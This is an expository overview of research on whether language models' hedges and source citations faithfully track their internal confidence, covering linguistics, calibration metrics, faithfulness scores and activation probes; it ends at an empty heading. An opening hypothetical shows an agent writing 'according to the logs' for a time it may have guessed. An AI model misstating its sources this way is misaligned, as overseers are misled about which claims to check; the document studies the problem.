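# Whether a language model's hedges and source citations reflect its internal state

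## What it means for a hedge or a source phrase to be faithful

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I think". A source phrase gives the origin of a claim, such as "apparently", "according to the logs", or a numbered citation. Readers use both to decide which claims to check and which to trust. They can rely on them only if they are faithful, meaning that a hedge depends on how confident the model is in its answer and a source phrase depends on where the information came from.

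Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and open files, to investigate a failed overnight job. The agent writes, "According to the logs, the job failed at 02:14." It may have read the time in the log, copied it from another agent's summary, or guessed it from how such jobs usually fail. The sentence is the same in all three cases and may be true in each.

The engineer cannot tell whether the agent read the log or guessed, though the two cases call for different responses. Opening the log again wastes a few minutes if the agent did read it. But if the agent guessed, it will tend to be right about ordinary failures and wrong about unusual ones, which are those the engineer most needs to hear about.

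### Hedges and evidentials in linguistics

The linguist George Lakoff, who gave hedges their name, described them in *Hedges* (1973) as "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". Most of his examples, such as "sort of", "technically" and "strictly speaking", concern category membership. He judges "a chicken is sort of a bird" to be true or nearly so, and "a robin is sort of a bird" to be false, because a robin is clearly a bird. Neither sentence expresses doubt, since the speaker knows what chickens and robins are.

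Researchers who study language models use "hedge" more broadly, for any phrase that lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to read hedged answers and give lower and upper bounds on the probability the AI seemed to assign to the answer being correct. In English, the bounds were about 23 percentage points apart on average. A hedge therefore conveys a range, and any method that turns "probably" into a single number loses some of that information.

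Source phrases have a grammatical counterpart called evidentials. Aikhenvald (2004) reports that in some languages every statement must specify the evidence behind it. In Tariana, an Arawak language of northern Brazil, the sentence "the dog bit the man" needs a suffix that marks the event as seen, heard, assumed or reported. English phrases such as "they say" are optional and do not form such a system.

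Evidentials mark a speaker's source and have no direct connection with truth or reliability, according to Aikhenvald (2023) in *Speaking about knowledge*. A speaker can mislead by deliberately using the wrong one, and a listener can challenge the evidential without disputing the claim. In a Wanka Quechua exchange she cites, one speaker uses the reported form to say that the other entered his house. The other asks who says so, and the first switches to the direct form and answers that plenty of people saw it happen.

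Some expressions mark both the source of a claim and the speaker's confidence in it. The reported form in Estonian suggests that the speaker does not vouch for the claim, whereas the one in Shipibo-Konibo, a Panoan language, carries no such doubt. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) glosses Turkish *gördü* as "saw" and *görmüş* as "apparently or reportedly saw", and adds that context and the speaker's stance also affect the choice between them. English "apparently" likewise works as both a source phrase and a hedge.

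Human evidential categories don't fit an AI agent very well. Aikhenvald found that Tariana speakers use the "assumed" form both for what they have read and for conclusions from reasoning or common sense. A time read in a printed log and a time guessed from habit could therefore take the same suffix. For language models, Karakaş and Şimşek instead propose distinguishing whether a claim rests on the input, retrieved documents, parametric memory (information retained from training), inference, or nothing.

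### Truth, calibration and faithfulness

Whether the job failed at 02:14 is a question about the world, and the engineer can settle it by looking at the server. Calibration is a property of many claims together, such as whether 60% of the answers that a model calls 60% certain are correct. Faithfulness concerns the link between a particular wording and a particular internal state. The test here is whether the agent would have written something different if it had not read the log and everything else had stayed the same.

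Any of these can hold without the others. If an agent guesses 02:14 and happens to be right, its sentence is true but its source phrase is unfaithful. If the agent reads the log correctly but the server's clock was an hour off, the source phrase is faithful even though the sentence is false.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make the same distinction for hedges. Eliminating factual errors requires the output to match the external world, whereas faithful uncertainty requires it to match the model's internal state. On their account, a model that is confident in a wrong answer and states it confidently has made an honest mistake. They estimate this intrinsic confidence by asking the same question repeatedly. If three of ten new answers contradict the original, intrinsic confidence is 0.7, and a separate faithfulness score compares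 that figure with the strength of the wording. This behavioural measure seems a reasonable stand-in for an internal state, but a model could also repeat an answer by rote while its activations carry some sign of doubt.

### Measuring stated confidence against correctness

Most published results use calibration or a closely related measure, but a perfectly calibrated model's hedges may not help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose model A answers twenty questions, gets twelve right, and attaches "60% sure" to every answer. Its stated confidence matches its accuracy, but the reader can't use it to find the eight wrong answers because every answer has the same label.

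Model B gets the same twelve right but writes "90% sure" on ten answers, nine of them correct, and "30% sure" on the other ten, three of them correct. It is calibrated too. A reader who checks only the 30% group will catch seven of the eight errors. Unlike A, B has discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Model C sorts its answers into the same two groups as B but overstates its confidence, writing 95% and 75% in place of 90% and 30%.

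Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\bigr|$$

For C the gaps are 0.05 and 0.45, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.25. For A and B it is zero.

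The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's stated confidence and its outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Each of A's twelve correct answers contributes (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and each of its eight wrong answers contributes 0.6² = 0.36, for an average of 0.24. B scores 0.15. C scores 0.25, slightly worse than A, even though C's labels are far more useful to someone looking for errors.

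AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. B's twelve correct and eight wrong answers make 96 pairs, of which 63 are in the right order, 30 are tied and 3 are in the wrong order. That gives (63 + 15) / 96 = 0.81. C gets the same figure because AUROC depends only on the ordering. A gets 0.5, which is chance level.

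| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all twenty | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on ten, 30% on ten | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| C | 95% on ten, 75% on ten | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

An AUROC of 0.81 is about what real systems achieve. Yona and colleagues find that published values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, and they argue that this is too low for a model to avoid errors just by not answering when unsure. In their simulation, with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still meant discarding about 28%. Calibration and discrimination can also move in opposite directions. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improved the discrimination of internal confidence measures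 but worsened their calibration.

None of these measures tests faithfulness, because they depend only on the stated numbers and whether the answers are correct, not on how the model arrived at the numbers. B might get its labels from some internal sense of doubt, or it might follow a rule such as "write 30% whenever the question names an obscure person". If B makes most of its mistakes on questions about obscure people, the two versions could produce identical scores.

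### Three ways to fail

The most basic failure is that the model has no internal distinction to express. When the agent begins to write "According to", nothing in its computation may separate a time it read from a time it guessed. Training it to choose its words more carefully would then be pointless. Yona and colleagues suspect that many factual errors are similar, because the model's internal states often lack the information needed to tell a right answer from a wrong one. They cite work in which models learned to report deliberate safety violations, an ability that did not carry over to factual mistakes. This is a conjecture, and they acknowledge the rival view that the information is there but current methods are too crude to extract it. Their case for faithful hedging does not depend on which view is right, because a model can represent uncertainty about an answer without having the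 information to tell whether the answer is wrong.

A model may also have the distinction internally but fail to put it into words. Terranova and colleagues compared four confidence signals on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities the model assigned to the answer options were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across repeated answers, hedges in ordinary language, and finally the percentages the model wrote when asked. Some information inside the model therefore seems to be missing from what it writes, though a comparison of averages cannot show which answers are affected.

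The hardest failure to notice is wording that follows a surface cue in the prompt instead of the model's internal state. Yona and colleagues warn that a model may learn to hedge whenever the prompt contains rare names, whatever its internal state. The agent could likewise write "according to the logs" whenever its prompt contains lines with timestamps, whether or not the claim came from them. The cue and the state usually occur together in everyday use, so the agent looks faithful. The failure is visible only when one occurs without the other, for instance when the log in the prompt ends at 01:50 and the agent cites it for a later event.

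These failures need different remedies. A model with no internal distinction has to acquire one. A model whose internal signal doesn't affect its wording may need only better training or prompting. A model that follows a cue needs examples in which the cue is misleading, and trainers who mistake its habit for real sensitivity will probably strengthen the habit. Because all three failures can produce similar outputs, much of the research examines the model's internals.

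### Reading and changing activations

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, point out. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The numbers at a given layer and token position are activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the revision at layer ℓ as a sum:

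$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately and often supplies recalled facts. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token, adds one token to the text, and runs again.

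Each run uses only the weights fixed in training and the text so far. In the log example, the agent therefore has no separate memory of having read a file. Any difference between reading the file and guessing has to come from the text, including the record of commands the agent ran, and from the activations the model computes from the text.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. For the log example, they could collect a few thousand runs, label each by whether the agent took the time from the log, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the label. High accuracy on runs not used in training would mean that the activations contain information that predicts the property.

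A probe's success does not mean that the model uses the information the probe detects. Later layers may never use it. The probe may also compute part of the answer itself. *Probing Classifiers (2021)* repeats a warning from Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema that a complex probe can infer features the network does not use. Or the probe may have detected something that correlates with the property. For example, prompts that contain a log are longer and have more digits, so a probe that detects length would score well on such runs. Lincroft and colleagues make the general point that observation reveals what a model represents and intervention reveals what it uses.

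In steering, one such intervention, researchers add a vector to the residual stream during a run without changing the weights. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation (2026)* describes a common way to get the vector, which is to average the activations over each of two contrasting groups of examples and take the difference. If one group contains hedged answers and the other plain ones, the difference is a candidate direction for hedging. If adding it makes the model write "probably" more often, the direction can influence the wording. But the model's own confidence may not be what normally sets the direction, since a vector for a generally timid style would also produce more hedges. Barez and colleagues caution, based on work on refusals, that finding a direction that steers a behaviour does not show that the model represents the behaviour only in that direction.

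Patching instead replaces activations with ones from another run. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". Researchers run both, then rerun the Colosseum prompt with the activation at one layer and position replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the change in this context. If it still outputs "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere. A single patch provides little evidence, so researchers usually repeat the test across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

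## Comparing the strength of a model's wording with its confidence

The usual test of faithful hedging compares how firmly a model words an answer with how consistently it gives that answer when asked again. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) use this test in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* It needs only the model's text, so outsiders can run it on closed models, whereas probing, steering and patching all need access to the model's activations.

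### The faithfulness score

The model first produces a single answer by choosing the most likely token at each step. A second language model then acts as a judge and extracts the assertions in the answer. For example, a reply that calls Barack Obama an American politician and adds "I think he was born in 1961" contains two assertions, the first stated flatly and the second hedged.

The judge then scores the decisiveness of each assertion $A$. This is the probability that a reader would give to $A$ being true, going only by the wording of the response $R$ to the question $Q$:

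$$\text{dec}(A) = \Pr[A \text{ is true} \mid R, Q]$$

The judge's instructions include sample ratings of 0.8 for an episode number introduced by "I think" and 0.5 for each episode in an answer that offers two possible episodes.

Next, the researchers put the same question to the model another $k = 20$ times, now with random sampling, so that the answers can vary. The judge checks whether each new answer contradicts the original. Intrinsic confidence is one minus the share that do:

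$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of contradicting answers}}{k}$$

Faithfulness is one minus the average gap between the two scores, taken over the $n$ assertions in the response:

$$\text{faithfulness}(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \bigl|\text{dec}(A_j) - \text{conf}(A_j)\bigr|$$

One test question was "Who was the screenwriter for The Dress?", and one model answered without hedging that it was Harold Pinter. Suppose, using invented counts, that 9 of the model's 20 further answers also name Pinter, 7 name Alex van Warmerdam, and 4 name other people. Eleven answers contradict the original, so confidence is 1 − 11/20 = 0.45. The original answer has a decisiveness of 1, so the gap between decisiveness and confidence is 0.55, and faithfulness is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

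If the model had written "it might have been Harold Pinter", and the judge had scored that at 0.5, the gap from the model's confidence of 0.45 would be 0.05 and faithfulness would be 0.95. Too much hedging also lowers the score: a phrase that the judge scores at 0.1 would leave a gap of 0.35 and a faithfulness of 0.65. Whether Pinter actually wrote the film doesn't affect the score.

The 2024 method counts contradictions between answers rather than differences, which can change whether a model is rated as confident. Semantic entropy, an older measure, groups repeated answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread across the groups. It puts two answers in the same group only if each implies the other. "Honolulu, Hawaii" implies "Hawaii" but not the reverse, so a model that alternates between them when asked where Obama was born would look unsure. The 2024 method would rate the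 same model as confident because the two answers don't contradict each other.

### Averaging over confidence levels

The simplest summary for a whole set of questions is the mean faithfulness score, which Yona and colleagues call mean faithful generation (MFG). Its weakness is that a model can score well without expressing any doubt. If a model never hedges, every decisiveness score is 1 and each answer's faithfulness equals its confidence, so MFG is just the model's average confidence. Such a model would score 0.9 if it gave the same answer 90% of the time when asked a question repeatedly.

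Conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) corrects for this. It sorts the answers into ten equal-width bins by confidence, averages faithfulness within each bin, and then averages the ten results:

$$\text{cMFG} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=1}^{10} \text{mean faithfulness in bin } b$$

Each confidence bin has equal weight in the average, so the few low-confidence answers count as much as the many high-confidence ones. A model that always sounds certain scores roughly 0.05 in the lowest bin, 0.15 in the next, and so on up to 0.95, for an average of 0.5.

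For this reason the 2024 paper treats 0.5 as the baseline, and in 2026 Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of any strategy whose decisiveness is independent of confidence. That is true of constant certainty, but it is not true in general. If a model words every answer with the same decisiveness $c$, its cMFG is

$$1 - \frac{c^2 + (1-c)^2}{2}$$

| Wording used for every answer | Decisiveness | cMFG |
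|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| A light hedge | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| A hedge such as "probably" | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| "About even" | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A model that attached "probably" to every sentence would get a cMFG of about 0.71, although readers could learn nothing about its confidence from its hedges. Choosing decisiveness uniformly at random between 0 and 1 gives 0.67. A cMFG near 0.5 is good evidence of a problem, but a score of 0.7 is evidence that hedges depend on confidence only if decisiveness and confidence also rise and fall together across answers.

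### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 study tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions. PopQA contains questions about people and works, many of them obscure, and Natural Questions consists of queries from real users. Without special prompting, cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. The models produced no hedges, even though the most confident of them had an average confidence of only about 0.8 on PopQA.

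Yona and colleagues then told the models to hedge when, and only when, they were uncertain. Gemini Ultra's cMFG score rose to 0.70 on PopQA, the best result in the study, but reached only 0.59 on Natural Questions. Adding examples of good hedging to the prompt raised GPT-4's score on PopQA to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's back to 0.53. For two of the best combinations of model and prompt, Yona and colleagues also plotted decisiveness against confidence and found only a weak correlation. The models had started to hedge, but often on the wrong answers. This plot is stronger evidence than the cMFG scores, because a model can score well on cMFG by hedging every answer the same way.

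The prompts also changed the models' answers. When asked who wrote the film *Break Up*, one model named Anne Rapp by default, but with the hedging prompt it wrote that the writer "might be Anne Meredith". Refusals, which the scores exclude, rose from 1% to as much as 10%.

These models are old, but the range of scores has not changed much since. In May 2026, Yona and colleagues reported that current state-of-the-art models score 0.5 to 0.7, which they interpreted as weak alignment between wording and confidence. Adding the same light hedge to every answer also gives a score in that range.

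The broadest recent comparison, which does not use cMFG, is *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (August 2026). It covers 30 models from three families on eight classification tasks and two generation tasks. It examines verbal confidence, the level a model states when asked, so it bears only indirectly on the hedges a model writes unprompted. The study compares this stated confidence with the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers in classification, and with semantic entropy in generation.

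On average, the association across individual items was weak. It was higher on easier items and for stronger base models (those without instruction tuning). How the researchers asked mostly affected which numbers the model gave. Cues about attitude raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the internal measure. Showing the model sample scores could preserve some of the ranking, as long as the model didn't mostly repeat one or two values. The study calls stated confidence a "lossy channel" because it carries some information about which answers are firmer, but the numbers are not calibrated.

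The evidence on instruction tuning conflicts. In the 30-model study, tuned models often stated higher confidence and had worse calibration. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 models and found that tuning consistently improved the calibration of confidence expressed in words or numbers. They attribute this to better compliance with the requested format. The two studies used different models and tasks, and it is too early to favor either result.

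### Letting each model define its own phrases

The decisiveness score interprets a model's hedges as people would. A model that wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident would mislead readers and score poorly, but anyone who knew the habit could still infer its confidence from its wording. Two studies tested whether models use hedges in this way, with consistent meanings that differ from the usual human ones.

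*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) builds dictionaries that score each phrase a model uses, such as "fairly certain", by the share of answers containing it that were correct. The paper does this for seven models on seven datasets, then uses each dictionary to predict accuracy on new questions.

Within the same dataset, the predictions had an average calibration error of 8 percentage points. On other datasets the error was 18 points, slightly worse than the 17 points for percentages the models gave when asked. The order of the phrases also varied between datasets. For example, "likely" might outrank "possibly" on medical questions but not on legal ones. The average rank correlation between datasets was 0.21, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, and the best model reached only 0.37.

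Accuracy tests calibration, however, and a phrase could track confidence faithfully while accuracy moved for other reasons. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, therefore replaced accuracy with sampling consistency. The value of a phrase $E$ is the average confidence of the $S$ sentences that contain it:

$$\text{MIC}_E = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s \,\ni\, E} \text{conf}(s)$$

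Liu and Cohan call this "marker internal confidence". They had thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer questions from eleven datasets with at most one hedge per sentence. They dropped phrases that appeared fewer than ten times and treated the absence of a hedge as a phrase of its own. They then checked how far each dictionary's values were from the model's confidence in new sentences, first in the same dataset and then in others.

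Every model had a higher average error across datasets (0.12 to 0.29) than within a dataset (0.08 to 0.16). For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

The rank order seemed to hold up much better than the values. Eleven of the thirteen models had rank correlations of at least 0.68, in sharp contrast to the 2025 result. But most of that consistency came from the sentences with no hedge. For most models, once Liu and Cohan removed those and compared only the actual hedges, the correlation fell steeply:

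| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

With one exception, the last column is similar to what Liu and colleagues found in 2025. The difference between hedging and not hedging carries over from one dataset to another, but the differences among "likely", "probably" and "I think" mostly don't.

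This is partly because the values are close together. Within a dataset, their standard deviation was between 8% and 29% of their mean. Both Gemini 3 models are at the low end, where phrases with an average value of 0.8 would typically differ from that average by only about 0.06. This narrow spread also makes the small errors within a dataset less impressive. If nearly every phrase goes with roughly the same confidence, a dictionary that gave every phrase the same value would probably predict almost as well.

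The confidence behind a given phrase also depended on how hard the questions were. For several models, it correlated with accuracy on the dataset at above 0.6. A model may use "probably" at about the same rate regardless of its confidence or the question's difficulty, so the word would appear with high confidence on easy questions and low confidence on hard ones.

Phrases with high values, however, accounted for most of the mismatch between wording and confidence. Liu and Cohan suggest that models use these phrases automatically, whereas low-value phrases reflect more genuine doubt. If so, "I'm really not sure" is a better guide to a model's confidence than "I believe". Adding a prompt from MetaFaith, a method for eliciting more faithful hedges, made the phrases even less distinct. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% of the mean to 13%.

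### Hedges in reasoning traces

Reasoning models write a long working text, or trace, before they answer. These traces often contain phrases such as "maybe" and "wait, let me check", and here too the clearest signal is whether any hedge appears. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) counted hedges in 5,455 traces from seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Answers were correct 96.1% of the time for the quarter of traces without hedges, compared with about 80% overall.

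Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, producing only seven traces without a hedge, four of which had correct answers. For that model and two others, the researchers could see only the company's summaries of the reasoning, so they counted hedges in a condensed version of what the model wrote.

For traces that do contain hedges, the same authors calculate a hedge-to-verify ratio:

$$\text{HVR} = \frac{\text{number of hedges}}{\text{number of checking phrases} + 1}$$

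The idea is that "maybe" matters less if the model goes on to check the point. The ratio separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, about the same as the 0.74 that semantic entropy reached with ten sampled answers. But trace length alone reached 0.70. Hard questions produce longer traces, which have more room for hedges, so some of the signal may have little to do with doubt. The study also measures only correctness, not whether the hedges match the model's confidence.

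In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) split each reasoning trace into steps, have a judge rate how decisive each step is, and estimate the model's confidence in three ways. The first, DeepConf, depends on how strongly the model's probabilities favour a few next tokens. The second, RCC, combines token probabilities with final-layer activations and carries confidence forward from earlier steps. The third adapts the sampling method by restarting the model from the text just before a step, generating ten continuations, and counting how many are consistent with the original step.

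The three confidence estimates gave different results on the same traces. Across whole traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf and only 0.10 with sampling. The choice of estimate therefore determines whether hedges in reasoning appear to follow confidence fairly well or hardly at all. Gani and colleagues suggest that token probabilities agree better with decisiveness because they depend on local wording, which includes the hedges. If so, the higher correlation arises partly because both measures depend on wording.

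The clearest result comes from pairs of models that differ only in whether they had extra training on reasoning traces. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, this training cut the average decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence rose slightly on both estimates, RCC and DeepConf. The decisiveness of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while its confidence rose slightly on RCC and dropped by nine points on DeepConf, much less than the change in wording. The training made the models' wording more hesitant without a matching drop in confidence. The hedges came from the style of the training text, since the reasoning traces were full of self-questioning.

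Confidence in reasoning traces tends to fall in a narrow range, which leaves many of the ten cMFG bins empty. Gani and colleagues therefore average only over the range each model uses and call the result cMFG\*. This adjustment is sensible, but it changes the baseline, so the summary scores need careful interpretation. A model whose confidence runs from 0.6 to 1.0 would score 0.8 instead of 0.5 by always sounding certain.

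The original Qwen2.5 7B had the highest score in the paired comparison, 0.91, on competition mathematics, where it was nearly always confident and nearly always worded its answers confidently. The two reasoning models in the main comparison scored between about 0.65 and 0.79, but these scores are not comparable with the 0.5 to 0.7 range for ordinary cMFG.

### The judge and the reader

All of these scores rely on a language model to turn wording into a number. To check their judge, Gemini Ultra, Yona and colleagues rewrote 100 answers with standard hedges. The judge's ratings generally agreed with a survey of how people interpret those hedges. They also labeled contradictions themselves, and confidence scores based on their own labels had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the judge's labels.

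The second check is reassuring, but the first is less so. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that the survey covered only 18 phrases. They collected human ratings for a far wider range of hedged sentences and ran the 2024 decisiveness prompt on them with newer judges. With GPT-5 as the judge, the mean squared error was 278 on a 100-point scale, or a typical error of about 17 points. A small model they trained for this task had a typical error of about 7 points.

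That comparison favours the small model somewhat, because it was trained on ratings from the same survey. Tao and colleagues had also discarded ratings far from the average, which makes people appear to agree more than they do. Still, an error of 17 points is large for a method whose results depend on differences of 10 or 20 points. The judge that Gani and colleagues used did worse on longer passages, where its correlation with human ratings was 0.63, compared with 0.88 for short answers.

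Even a perfect judge would have to decide whose reading of a hedge to reproduce, because readings vary by language. When Terranova and colleagues collected ranges from native speakers, Japanese speakers on average placed the hedged answers between 34% and 60%, and Italian speakers placed them between 47% and 69%. The differences were largest for the weakest phrases, which Italian and Hindi speakers rated higher, and the strongest, which Japanese speakers rated lower.

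These estimates are rough because each language had only seven to ten annotators. GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases, and for most of the languages no native speaker checked them before annotation began, so some of the variation may come from awkward phrasing. The researchers also excluded annotators who gave very low numbers to strong phrases or very high numbers to weak ones. This is a reasonable test of attention, but it may have removed some honest disagreement.

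When the models answered questions in the seven languages, their confidence was best calibrated in English, although the gap with French was not statistically significant. Lower accuracy in the other languages did not fully explain the difference. The study measured calibration, so it does not show whether a model's hedges reflect its confidence less faithfully in Japanese than in English. A judge tuned to English readers would be poorly suited to testing this.

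### Repeated agreement as a measure of confidence

The confidence half of the score is noisy because it relies on only 20 extra answers. If a model's true rate of agreement is 60%, the estimate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Because of this noise and the judge's errors, even a perfectly faithful model would score well below 1.

Counting only contradictions can also overstate a model's confidence. Under the judge's instructions, a refusal contradicts nothing. If a model named a screenwriter once and then declined to answer all 20 times, the formula would give it full confidence in the name, and the score would penalise it for having hedged. Vague repeats also raise measured confidence, because "the early 1900s" is compatible with many dates. That may be appropriate if the original answer was equally vague, since a vague answer is more likely to be correct, but it overstates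 confidence in a precise one.

A model can also be consistently wrong. Yona and colleagues imagine one that has picked up false beliefs from conspiracy forums. It repeats a falsehood every time, so its confidence is 1, and if it states the falsehood without hedging, its faithfulness is also 1. They consider this score correct. A calibrated model would have to hedge the claim, which in their view would misrepresent how firmly the model holds it. Yona and colleagues wrote in 2026 that "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. This is useful to know, but most people would take the phrase to mean more.

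Repetition is also only behaviour, and a model can repeat an answer by rote. How often it does so depends partly on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Liu and Cohan leave the effect of temperature on their results for future work.

No other measure of confidence is clearly the right one either. In multiple-choice tests by Terranova and colleagues, probabilities over the answer options performed best. But when the researchers let the models answer freely, average token probability had a calibration error of 0.54, worse than the 0.49 for ordinary hedges. They attribute this to token probability in free text reflecting fluency more than confidence in the answer.

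The main negative findings hold despite these objections. The 2024 models did not hedge at all on questions where their own answers conflicted, and no reasonable change to the judge or the number of samples would make that wording faithful. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret, because a low correlation between decisiveness and sampling consistency could mean that the hedges are arbitrary or that they reflect some other internal signal that resampling misses. Distinguishing these explanations requires examining the activations, for instance with probes trained to predict whether an answer is correct.

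## What a model's activations reveal about whether its answer is right

A correctness probe estimates from a model's activations whether the model's answer is right. If the probe predicts correctness better than the model's wording does, the activations contain information about reliability that the hedges leave out.

### Building a correctness probe

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, start with questions that have known answers, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?" (Hartford), and let the model respond freely. They compare each response with the known answer and label it 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, leaving out refusals. The labels apply only to that model, since another model would get different questions wrong.

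They also record the activations at every layer and token position. A linear probe takes the activations $h$ from one layer and position, gives each number a weight, and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

To fit the probe, researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is high for correct answers and low for wrong ones. They then pick the layer that works best on a second set of questions and report results on a third set not used in either step.

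How well a probe predicts whether an answer is right depends a good deal on which token's activations it is applied to. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the useful activations are those at "Hartford". On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, probes on Mistral 7B had an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the last token of the exact answer. The best score computed from output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75.

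At the end of the question, before the model wrote anything, the probe already had an AUROC of 0.76. A probe can score well at that point just by recognising the kinds of question the model usually gets wrong. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (June 2026) controls for one such cue, prompt length. Its probe predicts whether code the model is about to write will pass its tests. Prompt length alone predicts this better than chance, so the study removes from each activation whatever a straight-line fit on prompt length can explain.

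*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controls for more features of the question, in a model that runs its layers repeatedly. Adding activations to the output probabilities raised AUROC by 0.153, but by only about 0.05 when the baseline also included features of the question. Much of what a correctness probe detects may therefore be how hard the question is. Difficulty would still be a reasonable basis for a hedge, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

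*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of an internal truth signal to three earlier approaches. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed a model its own answer and measured the probability it gave to the word "True". Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network, SAPLMA, on activations from true and false statements. Burns and colleagues (2023) searched without labels for a direction in the activations that gives a claim and its negation opposite values.

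### Training a probe to predict semantic entropy

A probe can also learn to predict the model's own uncertainty, for which nobody needs to know the right answer. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, use semantic entropy for this, the measure of how widely repeated answers spread over groups with the same meaning. They calculate it from ten answers to each question:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

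Here $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If all ten answers mean "Paris", the entropy is 0. If six mean "Paris", three "Rome" and one "Naples", it is 0.90. If all ten have different meanings, it is 2.30.

Kossen and colleagues split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and trained a linear probe to predict a question's group from a single answer's activations. Once trained, the probe needs no extra samples. Its AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset, and only slightly lower when it was given activations from before the answer began. Some of the highest values came from a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions, where recognising the question type is nearly enough to predict the group.

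Another experiment makes that shortcut a less likely explanation elsewhere. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B TriviaQA questions with an added passage that made the answer easy to work out. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it hadn't been trained with such passages. The questions were the same, so the probe can't have been relying only on their wording, though it might have responded to the presence of a passage.

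On familiar datasets, these probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on correctness. On datasets left out of training, they beat the correctness probes by 8 to 11 AUROC points for short answers and 2 to 6 for longer ones. They still did worse than drawing the ten samples. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read than correctness because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world.

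### Probes on forecasting models

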